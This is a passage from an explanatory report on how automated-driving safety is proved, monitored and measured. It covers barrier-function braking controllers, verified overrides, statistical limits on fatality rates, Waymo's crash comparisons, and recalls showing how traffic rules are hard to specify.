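The first term is the distance the car uses up each second, and the second is the stopping distance it gains by slowing down. Now require that the margin shrink no faster than $h$ per second, or $\dot h \ge -h$. Rearranging gives

$$u \ge 6\left(1 - \frac{h}{v}\right) = 6\left(1 - \frac{11.25}{15}\right) = 1.5\ \text{m/s}^2$$

The car must therefore brake at 1.5 m/s² or more. If it were 18.75 metres away at the same speed, the margin would be zero and it would have to brake at the full 6 m/s². The table also shows a less cautious setting that lets the margin shrink twice as fast.

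| Distance at 15 m/s | Margin | Least braking if $\dot h \ge -h$ | Least braking if $\dot h \ge -2h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.75 m | 15 m | None | None |
| 30 m | 11.25 m | 1.5 m/s² | None |
| 25 m | 6.25 m | 3.5 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² |
| 20 m | 1.25 m | 5.5 m/s² | 5.0 m/s² |
| 18.75 m | 0 m | 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² |

The main software proposes an acceleration, and the controller makes the smallest change that satisfies the inequality. If the margin starts above zero and the inequality always holds, the margin can approach zero but never fall below it, so the car never hits the obstacle. A computer acts in steps, so the engineer also has to allow for the distance the car covers between steps, which at 15 m/s is 1.5 metres in a tenth of a second.

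The method works only if the car can always satisfy the inequality. If an engineer used the plain distance as the margin, the rule would allow the car to travel at 15 m/s when it is 15 metres from the obstacle. Stopping in that distance requires a deceleration of 7.5 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver. Finding a good margin is easy for one car and one obstacle, but steering, several moving road users and limited grip all make it harder. Selvaraj and colleagues consider this difficulty an important limitation of the method.

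### Monitors and overrides

A runtime monitor uses live measurements to check whether the vehicle is obeying its specification. On its own, it guarantees only that it will report a breach, and only if the measurements are correct. To prevent breaches, it has to predict them and switch to a safer controller.

In both Pek and Althoff's verification software and the lane-keeping feature's safety controller, a simple, verified program oversees a complex, unverified one and can overrule it. The developer therefore no longer needs to understand everything the complex program does. Zhao and colleagues note that nobody has settled whether developers must repeat their tests after every change to software that keeps learning. A proof about the simple program stays valid when developers retrain the complex one, because the proof doesn't depend on how the complex one works.

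The switch between the two programs also needs checking. Benjumea and colleagues modelled theirs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, and proved that the switch sends a speed of zero whenever the supervisor has requested a stop and otherwise passes commands on unchanged. The verified model sends the zero only when the next speed command arrives, so the proof doesn't cover navigation software that freezes while the robot is moving. The supervisor and the navigation software also shared a laser scanner and a computer, so one fault could disable both.

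Overrides can have several layers. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), each component that proposes a manoeuvre must also supply a fail-safe path. A verifier checks that path against the worst that other road users could do, and the system falls back on further layers if the proposal fails.

The best recent evidence on the drawbacks of overrides comes from a simulation study, *COSAFE* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026). It tested driving software on 46 routes, each with two to eight automated cars among other traffic. The study compared ARGUS, an existing override that protects each car separately, with its own system, also called COSAFE, in which a roadside computer coordinates the cars. The table gives results for three end-to-end driving models.

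| Driving model | Override | Collisions | Deadlocks | Average share of route completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | None | 21 | 4 | 89% |
| TCP | ARGUS | 10 | 6 | 91% |
| TCP | COSAFE | 2 | 1 | 94% |
| UniAD | None | 142 | 9 | 88% |
| UniAD | ARGUS | 25 | 18 | 77% |
| UniAD | COSAFE | 12 | 2 | 92% |
| VAD | None | 133 | 1 | 97% |
| VAD | ARGUS | 26 | 16 | 79% |
| VAD | COSAFE | 6 | 5 | 91% |

ARGUS prevented most of the collisions, but two of the three models then completed much less of their routes, partly because cars that each give way for their own safety can wait for one another indefinitely. Between 20% and 36% of ARGUS's interventions were unnecessary, meaning that no violation followed within three seconds when the same model drove without protection.

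An override can make driving more dangerous. When Wang and colleagues removed the coordination from COSAFE and let each TCP car choose the escape path that looked best for itself, collisions rose to 82, compared with 21 with no override. With the full system, TCP had two collisions, or six when messages were delayed by half a second. The full system also needs roadside equipment and cars that accept its instructions.

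How often an override intervenes also depends on the software it supervises. In simulation, Benjumea and colleagues' supervisor stopped the robot so often that they had to adjust the navigation software to keep the robot further from obstacles, and the supervisor still intervened several times afterward. Frequent interventions are a warning that the main software is poor, even if every intervention succeeds.

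### Learned perception and end-to-end driving

Proofs about neural networks themselves are much more limited. The survey *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023) describes verification of deep networks as little studied. One method it covers takes an image that the network classifies correctly and searches a region of slightly altered images for one that the network misclassifies. If an exhaustive search finds none, the classification is safe from changes of that kind. This result applies only to that image and its near neighbours, and an image of a pedestrian in an unfamiliar coat may not be close to any image that the developer checked.

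A proof also needs a specification, and nobody has a mathematical definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. An engineer can write down exactly what a braking controller should do, but can usually specify a pedestrian detector only through examples.

The 2025 and 2026 systems described here avoid the problem by treating the learned model as a black box and checking its output. In *SanDRA* (2025), a large language model makes driving decisions, and the system uses reachable sets to check whether the car can carry out each one safely. It also calculates a fail-safe path in parallel in case the model chooses badly. COSAFE likewise overrides end-to-end models and one driven by a language model without changing them.

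This works for decisions but not for perception. If an end-to-end model misses a cyclist, a separate checker can step in only if its own sensors and software detect the cyclist, and that software is usually a neural network too. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures of both overrides to imperfect perception. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects obstacles as soon as they come into view, and Benjumea and colleagues leave sensor processing out of their proof. A verified override therefore moves the unproved part from the driving model to the perception system the override relies on. This is still an improvement, since detecting that something is in the way is easier than driving well around it.

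### Is a proof about a model worth anything on the road?

All these guarantees apply to a mathematical model, which may not capture the ice, worn tyres and unexpected human behaviour found on real roads. Zhao and colleagues, who favour formal methods, rate them above simulation and road tests for covering many scenarios but below both for realism. Selvaraj and colleagues concede that their proofs are only as valid as their models. They could add delays and disturbances to the models, but the invariants would then be harder to find.

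The usual reply to doubts about a proof's realism is that its assumptions are listed explicitly, and the car can monitor many of them while it drives. For example, it can measure how long each control cycle takes and whether the brakes deliver what the controller requested. Pek and Althoff's prediction method stops assuming that a road user will obey a rule once that person has broken it.

Monitoring helps only if the warning comes early enough. For the car travelling at 15 m/s, a wet road might limit braking to 4 m/s² instead of 6. If the car detects this 30 metres from the obstacle, it still has a margin of 1.9 metres, and the same barrier rule raises its minimum braking from 1.5 to 3.5 m/s², so it stops in time. If it detects the problem only when it brakes fully at 18.75 metres, it hits the obstacle at 31 km/h.

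A car that has only braked gently has no direct evidence that it can brake at 6 m/s². It has to infer the grip from rain, temperature or slight wheel slip, or assume a lower limit and drive more slowly. It is even harder to monitor for undetected pedestrians. A second, different kind of sensor may reveal the mistake, but a proof about braking cannot establish how often both sensors will miss the same person.

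## How can anyone show that a numerical risk limit is met?

A proof about braking does not yield a death rate. A manufacturer that wants to claim one has to estimate it from driving, simulation or both. The simplest evidence is a long distance driven without a death. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $e^{-\lambda n}$. To support a limit at 95% confidence, the distance has to be so long that a fleet exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of covering it without a death:

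$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05, \qquad n = \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3.0}{\lambda}$$

For a limit of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, $n$ is about 250 million miles. For the EU's indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, it is about 30 million hours, or 900 million miles at 30 mph. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) traces the same formula to an annex of ISO 21448, which uses it to set the distance for test drives.

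Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation published the best-known version of this calculation in 2016. Using a benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they got 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph about twelve and a half years. They concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test driving alone.

A fleet that is safer than the limit can also easily fail the test. Over 250 million miles, a fleet with half the permitted death rate has only a 22% chance of no deaths, and a fleet with a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74% chance. A tester can allow for one death but must decide this in advance, and the required distance then rises to 395 million miles. Betschinske and colleagues point out that testers may not extend a failed test, because that would give an unsafe system extra chances to pass. They also quote a draft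 ISO specification that suggests about as much road testing for level 3 systems as for today's driver assistance, which is far less than the formula would require.

### What driverless cars have driven so far

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares their crashes with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same areas, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It counts every crash, whoever was at fault.

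| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag opens in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

Waymo publishes its 95% confidence intervals only as charts, but its figures imply about 183 injury crashes, compared with 1,024 expected for human drivers, and 3 serious ones, compared with 58. An exact Poisson calculation, the kind Waymo uses for its crash rates, puts the reduction at roughly 79% to 85% for injury crashes and 85% to 99% for serious ones. These ranges account for chance but not for errors in the human benchmark.

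The reduction varies widely by crash type. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where 404 were expected, and in 88 rear-end injury crashes, where 169 were expected. The methods come from peer-reviewed studies by Waymo's own researchers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that the largest of these studies covered 56.7 million miles and also found the biggest reduction at intersections.

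Nobody can yet judge whether Waymo meets a limit on deaths. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result, and it does not report fatal crashes separately. Any fatal crashes it has confirmed from police reports must be among the three serious crashes. If none of the three was fatal, the lowest limit the data would support at 95% confidence is 1.10 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which happens to equal the national death rate for 2025. If all three were fatal, the lowest limit would be 2.9.

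Even that comparison needs matching units. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet's record counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing it with the rate of crashes would make an average fleet look almost 1.8 times as dangerous as it was. The same mistake is possible with a death rate for all traffic.

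### Independent checks and disputed benchmarks

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the operators' federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Setting aside the vehicles' expensive sensors and company branding, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They judged that 22% of the 736 crashes met or might meet that test. The preprint has not yet been peer reviewed.

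Sixty-four of those crashes involved Waymo cars with no driver, over about 50 million miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. Allowing only for chance, the reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%. The Waymo cars hit other vehicles from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. The second figure counts against the worry, at least for this fleet, that robotaxis would brake so oddly that people kept hitting them from behind. The data included no fatal crashes, but a fleet with a rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles would have a 55% chance of driving 50 million miles without a death.

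The IIHS results differ by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures measure different outcomes, and Waymo weights its benchmark towards dense districts, whereas the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues used whole urban areas. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the lower IIHS figure may also reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable.

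Waymo's own injury figure also depends on a correction for underreporting. The company assumes that human drivers fail to report 32% of injury crashes, a national estimate that may not fit these cities. Without the correction, the 82% reduction would be 74%.

Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) attribute most of Waymo's safety advantage over the average fleet to automatic emergency braking, not to its driving software. Waymo replies that such braking reduces only rear-end crashes, by half, and that these are about a quarter of all crashes. Automatic braking could therefore account for a reduction of about 12%, not 82%.

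Insurance claims are a second source of evidence. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models with modern driver assistance. The insurer Swiss Re did the analysis with Waymo, so it isn't fully independent, but it does suggest that the age of the human-driven cars explains little of the difference.

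Waymo's comparison with human drivers does not exclude drunk or inattentive ones. Waymo says that it cannot calculate a crash rate for everyone else because nobody knows how many miles impaired people drive, and that the comparison is meant to measure the effect on traffic as it is now. That is a fair account of what the figures mean, but regulators who ask for a "competent and careful" driver want a comparison with sober, attentive drivers.

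Jang also found that in 52% of driverless crashes, the car was empty, so it had no occupants to injure. Among crashes above a set severity, someone was injured in 28% of those involving a driverless car, 44% of those involving a driverless car with people inside, and 66% of those involving human drivers. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the gap between driverless cars and human drivers. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone, inside or outside the car, and that airbags open whether or not the car is occupied. The identical 82% reduction in airbag crashes is good evidence for Waymo's reply.

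By a rough calculation, the 82% reduction would shrink to about 72% if all Waymo's crashes had injured people as often as Jang's occupied ones, and to 56% if careful drivers also crash 37% less than average, as in the invented American example used earlier. That is still a large benefit on the roads where the cars drive. These are exclusively pre-mapped urban roads, according to Quartz (2026), and Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways.

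According to Infobae, Koopman argues that dashboards of aggregate crash figures can serve as public relations that plays down edge cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. Waymo's crash rates, for example, don't count a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine unless there is also a collision.

Nobody can calculate a crash rate for other companies, because they don't publish their driverless mileage. Jang instead compares the types of crash that driverless cars and human drivers have. In rear-end crashes above the severity threshold, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck them, whereas human drivers strike and are struck equally often. Without Waymo's crashes, the figure is about 14, but the plausible range is 0 to 45. This method can show whether a company's crashes differ in type from those of human drivers, but not whether its cars crash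 often.

### Estimating risk scenario by scenario

A developer can't wait for 250 million miles before the first release. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, describe how to estimate the risk from simulations instead. For each scenario $i$ in the ODD, let $e_i$ be how often it occurs per hour (the exposure), $p_i$ the probability that the ADS crashes in it, and $s_i$ the severity, here the probability that a crash kills someone. The risk is

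$$R = \sum_i e_i\, p_i\, s_i$$

Exposure comes from recordings of ordinary traffic, and crash probability from simulation. An invented example with two scenarios looks like this.

| Scenario | Times per hour | Chance of a crash | Chance that a crash kills | Deaths per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | 0.01 | 10⁻⁴ | 5% | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Car cuts in | 2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.1% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Total | | | | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |

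The total is below 10⁻⁷. Simulating encounters with about 30,000 pedestrians without a crash would support the 10⁻⁴ figure at 95% confidence. The car would need three million hours on the road to meet that many pedestrians.

The saving depends on having all the scenarios. Suppose the developer has overlooked one that occurs once in 10,000 hours and ends in a crash 1% of the time, and that a tenth of those crashes are fatal. It adds 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, more than the other two scenarios combined. A recording campaign of 10,000 hours has a 37% chance of missing it. Op den Camp and de Gelder call the number of possible scenarios "virtually infinite" and want European organisations to link their databases and measure how well the combined set covers a given ODD. That should reduce the number of missing scenarios, but coverage measures calculated from recordings cannot account for scenarios that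 nobody recorded.

The simulation must also be credible. If real pedestrians in dark coats are harder to detect than simulated ones, and the true crash probability is three times as high as the simulated one, the total in the example becomes 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. Op den Camp and de Gelder therefore require evidence that the models of sensors, vehicles and people match reality, and that evidence has to come from physical tests.

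A risk estimate can include perception errors directly. *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) describes a model in which a car moves between normal driving, hazards it has noticed and hazards it has overlooked, each with its own chance of an accident. Popov and colleagues took the timing of hazards from drone recordings of German motorways, which contained more than 16,000 moments when a collision could have been less than five seconds away. In their model, the perception system can fail more often than the limit on accidents would suggest, because most failures happen when nothing dangerous is near. The model assumes that overlooked hazards last about as long as the others, but Popov and colleagues acknowledge that hard-to-see hazards may be a different kind.

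Testing for dangerous behaviour instead of harm also reduces the test miles needed. Suppose a limit allows one injury per 100 million miles from needless emergency braking, and one needless braking in 1,000 injures someone. The limit then equals one needless braking per 100,000 miles, and 300,000 miles without a needless braking would support it, instead of 300 million miles without an injury. Betschinske and colleagues warn that the share of needless brakings that cause injury may depend on the system. For example, a car that brakes for shadows under busy bridges will more often have someone close behind.

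They assessed ten such ways to reduce test driving and concluded that each has substantial shortcomings and that none can fully replace road tests. The ratings are their own judgement, and their worked example is an emergency brake, which is much simpler than an ADS.

### Rare crashes and near misses

Simulation can spend most of its computing time on encounters that had no chance of ending in a crash. Importance sampling simulates dangerous encounters more often than they really occur, then corrects for this by weighting each simulated crash by its real frequency divided by its frequency in the simulation.

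Suppose that in one encounter in 1,000 the pedestrian steps out less than ten metres ahead. The developer makes this happen in half of 10,000 runs, and the car crashes in 250 of those runs. Each crash has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimated crash probability is 250 × 0.002/10,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁵. Ordinary sampling would need about five million runs to produce as many crashes.

The method depends on the developer knowing which encounters are dangerous. Each of the other 5,000 runs represents about two ordinary encounters, so a single unexpected crash among them would add 2 × 10⁻⁴ to the estimate and make it five times as large.

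Developers can estimate the crash rate on real roads from near misses, which are far more common than crashes. Suppose cars come within 1.5 seconds of a collision 1,000 times per million miles, within 1 second 100 times and within half a second 10 times. If the pattern continues, they collide once per million miles. Extreme value analysis is the statistical version of this extrapolation. It works for conflicts that get gradually worse, such as following too closely. It can miss crashes caused by a failure to detect a cyclist, because the car may go from no apparent conflict straight to a crash.

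Using minor crashes to estimate the risk of serious ones is a similar shortcut. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that low-severity events need fewer miles for a statistical conclusion, and that 6.1 million miles were enough to detect moderate to large differences in them. Waymo's later record can be used to test whether minor harm predicts serious harm. The human benchmark has about 18 injury crashes for every serious one. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes should have included about ten serious ones, but there were three. Extrapolating from injury crashes would have overestimated serious crashes in this case, though it would underestimate them for a fleet that has few minor crashes but sometimes fails to see pedestrians at speed.

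### Adding what engineers already believe

Proofs, simulations and track tests give engineers some reason to think a system is safe before it has driven far. Bayesian statistics can combine this with road miles, but the answer may depend on details of the prior belief that nobody can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference asks for one modest statement, such as "we are 90% sure that the death rate is at most $\varepsilon$", and assumes the worst about everything else. In the worst case, the remaining 10% of belief lies just above the limit $\lambda$, where a system could most easily drive a long way without a death. If $\theta$ is the initial confidence, then after $n$ miles without a death

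$$P(\text{limit met}) \ge \frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n} + (1-\theta)e^{-\lambda n}}$$

Take a limit of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles and an $\varepsilon$ of one tenth of that.

| Initial confidence | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

The method requires more driving than the plain calculation if the starting confidence is 50%, and would require none if it were 95%. Any reduction in driving comes entirely from the prior evidence, so a reviewer mainly needs to know what justifies the 90% starting confidence. A proof about braking can't justify it if most of the risk lies in perception. A record of earlier systems that passed the same checks and then proved safe in service would be much better support.

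### When the software changes

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same, so strictly, each software version needs its own test. Popov and colleagues consider arguments from mileage impractical for mass deployment because manufacturers update the software so often.

Waymo pools the miles from all its releases. It argues that separating them would leave too little data for firm conclusions, that researchers routinely group different manufacturers' versions of a safety feature, and that recent miles dominate because the fleet has grown. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's record to date, but it is a weak check on the newest release. If a fleet has driven 250 million miles with 0.6 injury crashes per million, and an update doubles that rate for the next 20 million miles, the pooled rate rises only to 0.64.

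A manufacturer can also calculate how an update affects its confidence that the limit is met. Suppose it is 95% sure that its current version has a death rate of at most $\varepsilon$, and its engineers think there is a 10% chance that an update has pushed the rate over the limit. Its confidence in the new version is then 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%. By the formula above, it would take another 108 million miles without a death to get back to 95%. Waymo's fleet drove about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June. At that rate, the extra miles would take more than six months, and Waymo would probably have changed the software again by then.

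Scenario-based evidence is easier to reuse after a software update. How often pedestrians step out depends mainly on the street, so the developer can keep the exposure figures and rerun the simulations with the new software. Those figures need revising only if the car now drives differently, for example by taking narrower streets.

Developers can also get an answer sooner by measuring less severe outcomes. At its recent pace, Waymo drives about 17 million miles a month. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 64 injury crashes, 3.6 serious-injury crashes and 0.2 deaths. Within a month, Waymo could show that a release beat the human benchmark on injuries. It could barely show the same for serious injuries if there were none, but a month would be too short to show it for deaths.

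Because no one can prove before release that a vehicle meets the limit, Junietz and colleagues recommend that manufacturers monitor accidents, critical situations and near misses in the field, as aviation does, and correct the system whenever they find a flaw. ISO 21448 requires monitoring in service, which can include checking whether the risk estimate made at release was accurate. Op den Camp and de Gelder want early warning when a vehicle responds differently than expected, including after an over-the-air update. A European project, CERTAIN, is due to develop methods for this by 2028.

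Monitoring detects a large increase in risk much sooner than a small one. Suppose an update runs on 5% of a fleet like Waymo's and raises injury crashes tenfold. Those cars would have about five injury crashes a month instead of one every two months, so the manufacturer could withdraw the update before it reached the other cars. If the update raised injury crashes by only 20%, the manufacturer would need about 250 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting the increase (with a 5% risk of a false alarm). That is more than a year of driving for the whole fleet.

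Showing that a risk limit is met is even harder for outsiders. Teoh and colleagues read every crash report, but they call this method unsustainable as fleets grow, and IIHS says the federal system cannot support continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Jang used a language model to read the reports instead. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model's output matched in only 7. Jang attributes the mismatches to the wording of the reports, which the operators write themselves.

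## Why is it hard to turn a high-level safety rule into an engineering specification?

A rule has to be precise before anyone can prove or measure compliance with it. Every driver understands "yield to a pedestrian who is about to cross," but an engineer has to make about a dozen decisions before testing it on a track.

### From a traffic rule to a test

Suppose an ADS approaches a crossing without traffic lights at 10 m/s (36 km/h). The developer first replaces the words of the rule with quantities the car can measure. All values in this example are invented.

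| Words in the rule | Possible definition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Any person outside a vehicle, including wheelchair users | A passenger about to get out of a car |
| About to cross | Within 1 m of the kerb, and likely to step into the road within 3 s | Someone who runs out from further back |
| Yield | Stay out of the crossing until the person has left the car's lane | Whether the person felt safe enough to go |

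The omissions matter in practice. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child outside a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that federal investigators found the child had got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between it and the car ahead. She never stood at the kerb. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* cites a CNN analysis of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly came within inches of people lawfully crossing. To exclude such passes, a developer has to add a minimum clearance to the requirement to yield.

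"About to cross" also describes an intention, which no sensor can observe. A prediction model estimates it from position and movement, and the developer chooses how high the probability must be before the car yields. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people standing near the kerb are going to cross. With a threshold of 50%, the car yields to 190 of them and to 80 people who are waiting for a bus. With a threshold of 20%, it yields to 199 of them and to 320 others. The lower threshold protects nine more people but adds 240 needless stops, about 27 for each additional person protected. The traffic rule does not specify how many needless stops are acceptable for that protection.

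The car also needs room to yield. If it responds in half a second and brakes at a comfortable 3 m/s², it needs 21.7 metres. The developer might apply the rule only beyond that distance and leave closer encounters to emergency braking:

$$\square\big((\text{about to cross} \land d \ge 21.7) \rightarrow (\text{outside crossing}\;\mathcal{W}\;\text{person clear})\big)$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the crossing in metres, and $\mathcal{W}$ is the "weak until" used earlier for a car stopped after a collision. At 15 m/s the car needs 45 metres, so if the developer adjusts the exemption's distance for speed, a faster car has to yield less often. The specification therefore also needs a limit on approach speed, which was not in the original rule.

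Next comes the permitted failure rate. Suppose the developer's risk budget allows 10⁻⁷ collisions of this kind per hour, the car meets two such pedestrians an hour, and one in 200 is hit when the car fails to yield, because most people step back. The car may then fail to yield with a probability of at most

$$\frac{10^{-7}}{2 \times \frac{1}{200}} = 10^{-5}\ \text{per encounter}$$

The developer might allocate 4 × 10⁻⁶ of this to perception, 5 × 10⁻⁶ to prediction and 10⁻⁶ to braking. Even with the lower threshold, the prediction model misses one crossing pedestrian in 200, which is 1,000 times its share.

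A test engineer might finally receive a requirement for a dry, well-lit street, where a car is 25 metres away and approaching at 10 m/s when an adult-sized dummy one metre from the kerb starts moving towards the road at 1.4 m/s. The car must stay out of the crossing until the dummy has left the car's lane, in all 299 runs. This requirement is clear, but passing it shows only with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 1% for one dummy in good weather, whereas the original limit on failure probability was a thousand times stricter and covered everyone.

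### Words left open on purpose

Legislators use words such as "reasonable" and "careful" because they can't list every situation in advance. A court can decide what care was reasonable after an accident, when it knows the facts, but an engineer has to decide beforehand for every street.

"Drive carefully near schools" does not tell an engineer whether to set a car's approach speed at 17 mph or 15, a difference that might have mattered when a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 before contact, and that its model of a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. Waymo's defence is about how well the car reacted, but the federal regulator, NHTSA, is also asking how the car was meant to behave near schools at drop-off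 time. On Waymo's figures, the same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car doing just under 16 mph. A slightly lower approach speed might therefore have prevented the collision, although the child would also have been in a slightly different place. The appropriate speed may end up being decided by the investigation, after the collision.

### Facts and estimates

Some traffic rules are much more precise. In Texas, a driver approaching a stopped school bus displaying its stop signals must stop and stay stopped. Waymo's cars have repeatedly broken this rule in Austin.

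One violation, on 12 January 2026, began with the car doing the right thing. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigator, describes an empty Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. The car asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. (Five human drivers passed it too, and nobody was hurt.)

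In logic, the rule is "if the signals are active, stay stopped". The formula refers to the actual signals, but the car can act only on what its sensors and its assistant report. Once the car had accepted the answer "No", it was following the rule according to the information it had.

A developer can write the rule in terms of probability instead. Suppose the car's own sensors put the chance of active signals at 90%, and a remote assistant gives the wrong answer 2% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is still

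$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.98} \approx 16\%$$

A rule that let the car move only when this chance was below 0.1% would have kept it stationary. For one answer to bring the chance below 0.1%, the assistant could wrongly answer "No" for only about one in 9,000 active buses. The developer must then choose the threshold and show that the car's probabilities are accurate, which is a new requirement on the perception software.

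### Hazards that nobody listed

Earlier violations had a different cause, according to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars not to get in the way of "priority vehicles", including school buses. In August 2025 it released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend. After that, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on.

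Staying stopped for a school bus and clearing the way are both sensible rules, but they can conflict. Developers can rank conflicting rules, as in a rulebook, only if they have noticed the conflict. ISO 21448 calls such a gap an "insufficiency of specification". Here the triggering condition was a stop for a school bus in which the car seemed to be in the way, and Waymo's software put clearing the way above staying stopped. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, and the company corrected it in all 3,067 affected vehicles with a software update between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

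Other recalls in 2026 are similar. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that, on faster roads, might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane they might be unable to cross. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers cars that drove at speed into motorway construction zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both.

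CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November 2026, after construction-zone problems recurred despite corrective action earlier in the year. Three cars had entered a closed construction area, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding traffic back. The second case shows how easily a list can miss something, because a rule about making way for police cars does not cover officers who want everyone to stay behind them.

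Under ISO 21448, developers are supposed to find enough of the dangerous situations before release. Koopman and Widen doubt that this is always possible, because hazards may be "heavy-tailed", with very many kinds, each very rare. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds, and a car meets each one once in 100 million miles on average, so that it meets some hazard about every 10,000 miles. After ten million miles of testing, the developer has seen about 950 kinds. Even if engineers fix all of these perfectly, the car still meets an unknown hazard about every 11,000 miles. Koopman and Widen think UL 4600 handles this problem better than ISO 21448, because it allows for substantial uncertainty at release and requires field measurements to manage it.

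### Dividing a limit among components

The pedestrian example set perception's allowed failure probability at 4 × 10⁻⁶ per encounter. A developer might try to meet this with two detectors, one using cameras and one using lidar, that each miss one pedestrian in 500. If their misses are independent, the probability that both miss the same person is (1/500)², or exactly 4 × 10⁻⁶. But if only 1% of each detector's misses come from a shared cause, such as heavy rain, the probability rises to about 2.4 × 10⁻⁵. That is about six times perception's share and more than twice the budget for the whole car.

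Adding up the shares also assumes that a component's failures can be defined separately from those of other components. The school-bus recall is a counterexample, because the change was in prediction but the feature that went wrong was a driving decision, and that feature had been in the cars before without causing this behaviour. A new prediction method could score better on prediction tests and still make the car less safe if another component uses its output in a way the tests do not cover.

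Remote assistance is also a component, and its share of the budget usually depends on requests arriving at a manageable rate. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that in December 2025, Waymo's cars froze and blocked other traffic because a power failure in San Francisco had left traffic lights dark. If an event like this affects every car at once, they may all need human help at the same time.

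### Examples in place of a specification

Engineers can usually specify a learned detector only through examples, so anything missing from the examples is also missing from the specification. Koopman and Widen describe training data with too few people in yellow clothes. A detector trained on this data may fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow, or fail to detect a person at all. If one person in 1,000 wears yellow and the detector misses every one of them, it can still detect 99.9% of people.

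After the first violations in Austin, Waymo met with the school district to discuss collecting data of this kind, which it described as "data collection of various light patterns and conditions". New examples can greatly improve a detector, but a written requirement for the data would have to list the light patterns, bus models, weather and viewing angles to include, and that list can be incomplete, just as a list of hazards can.

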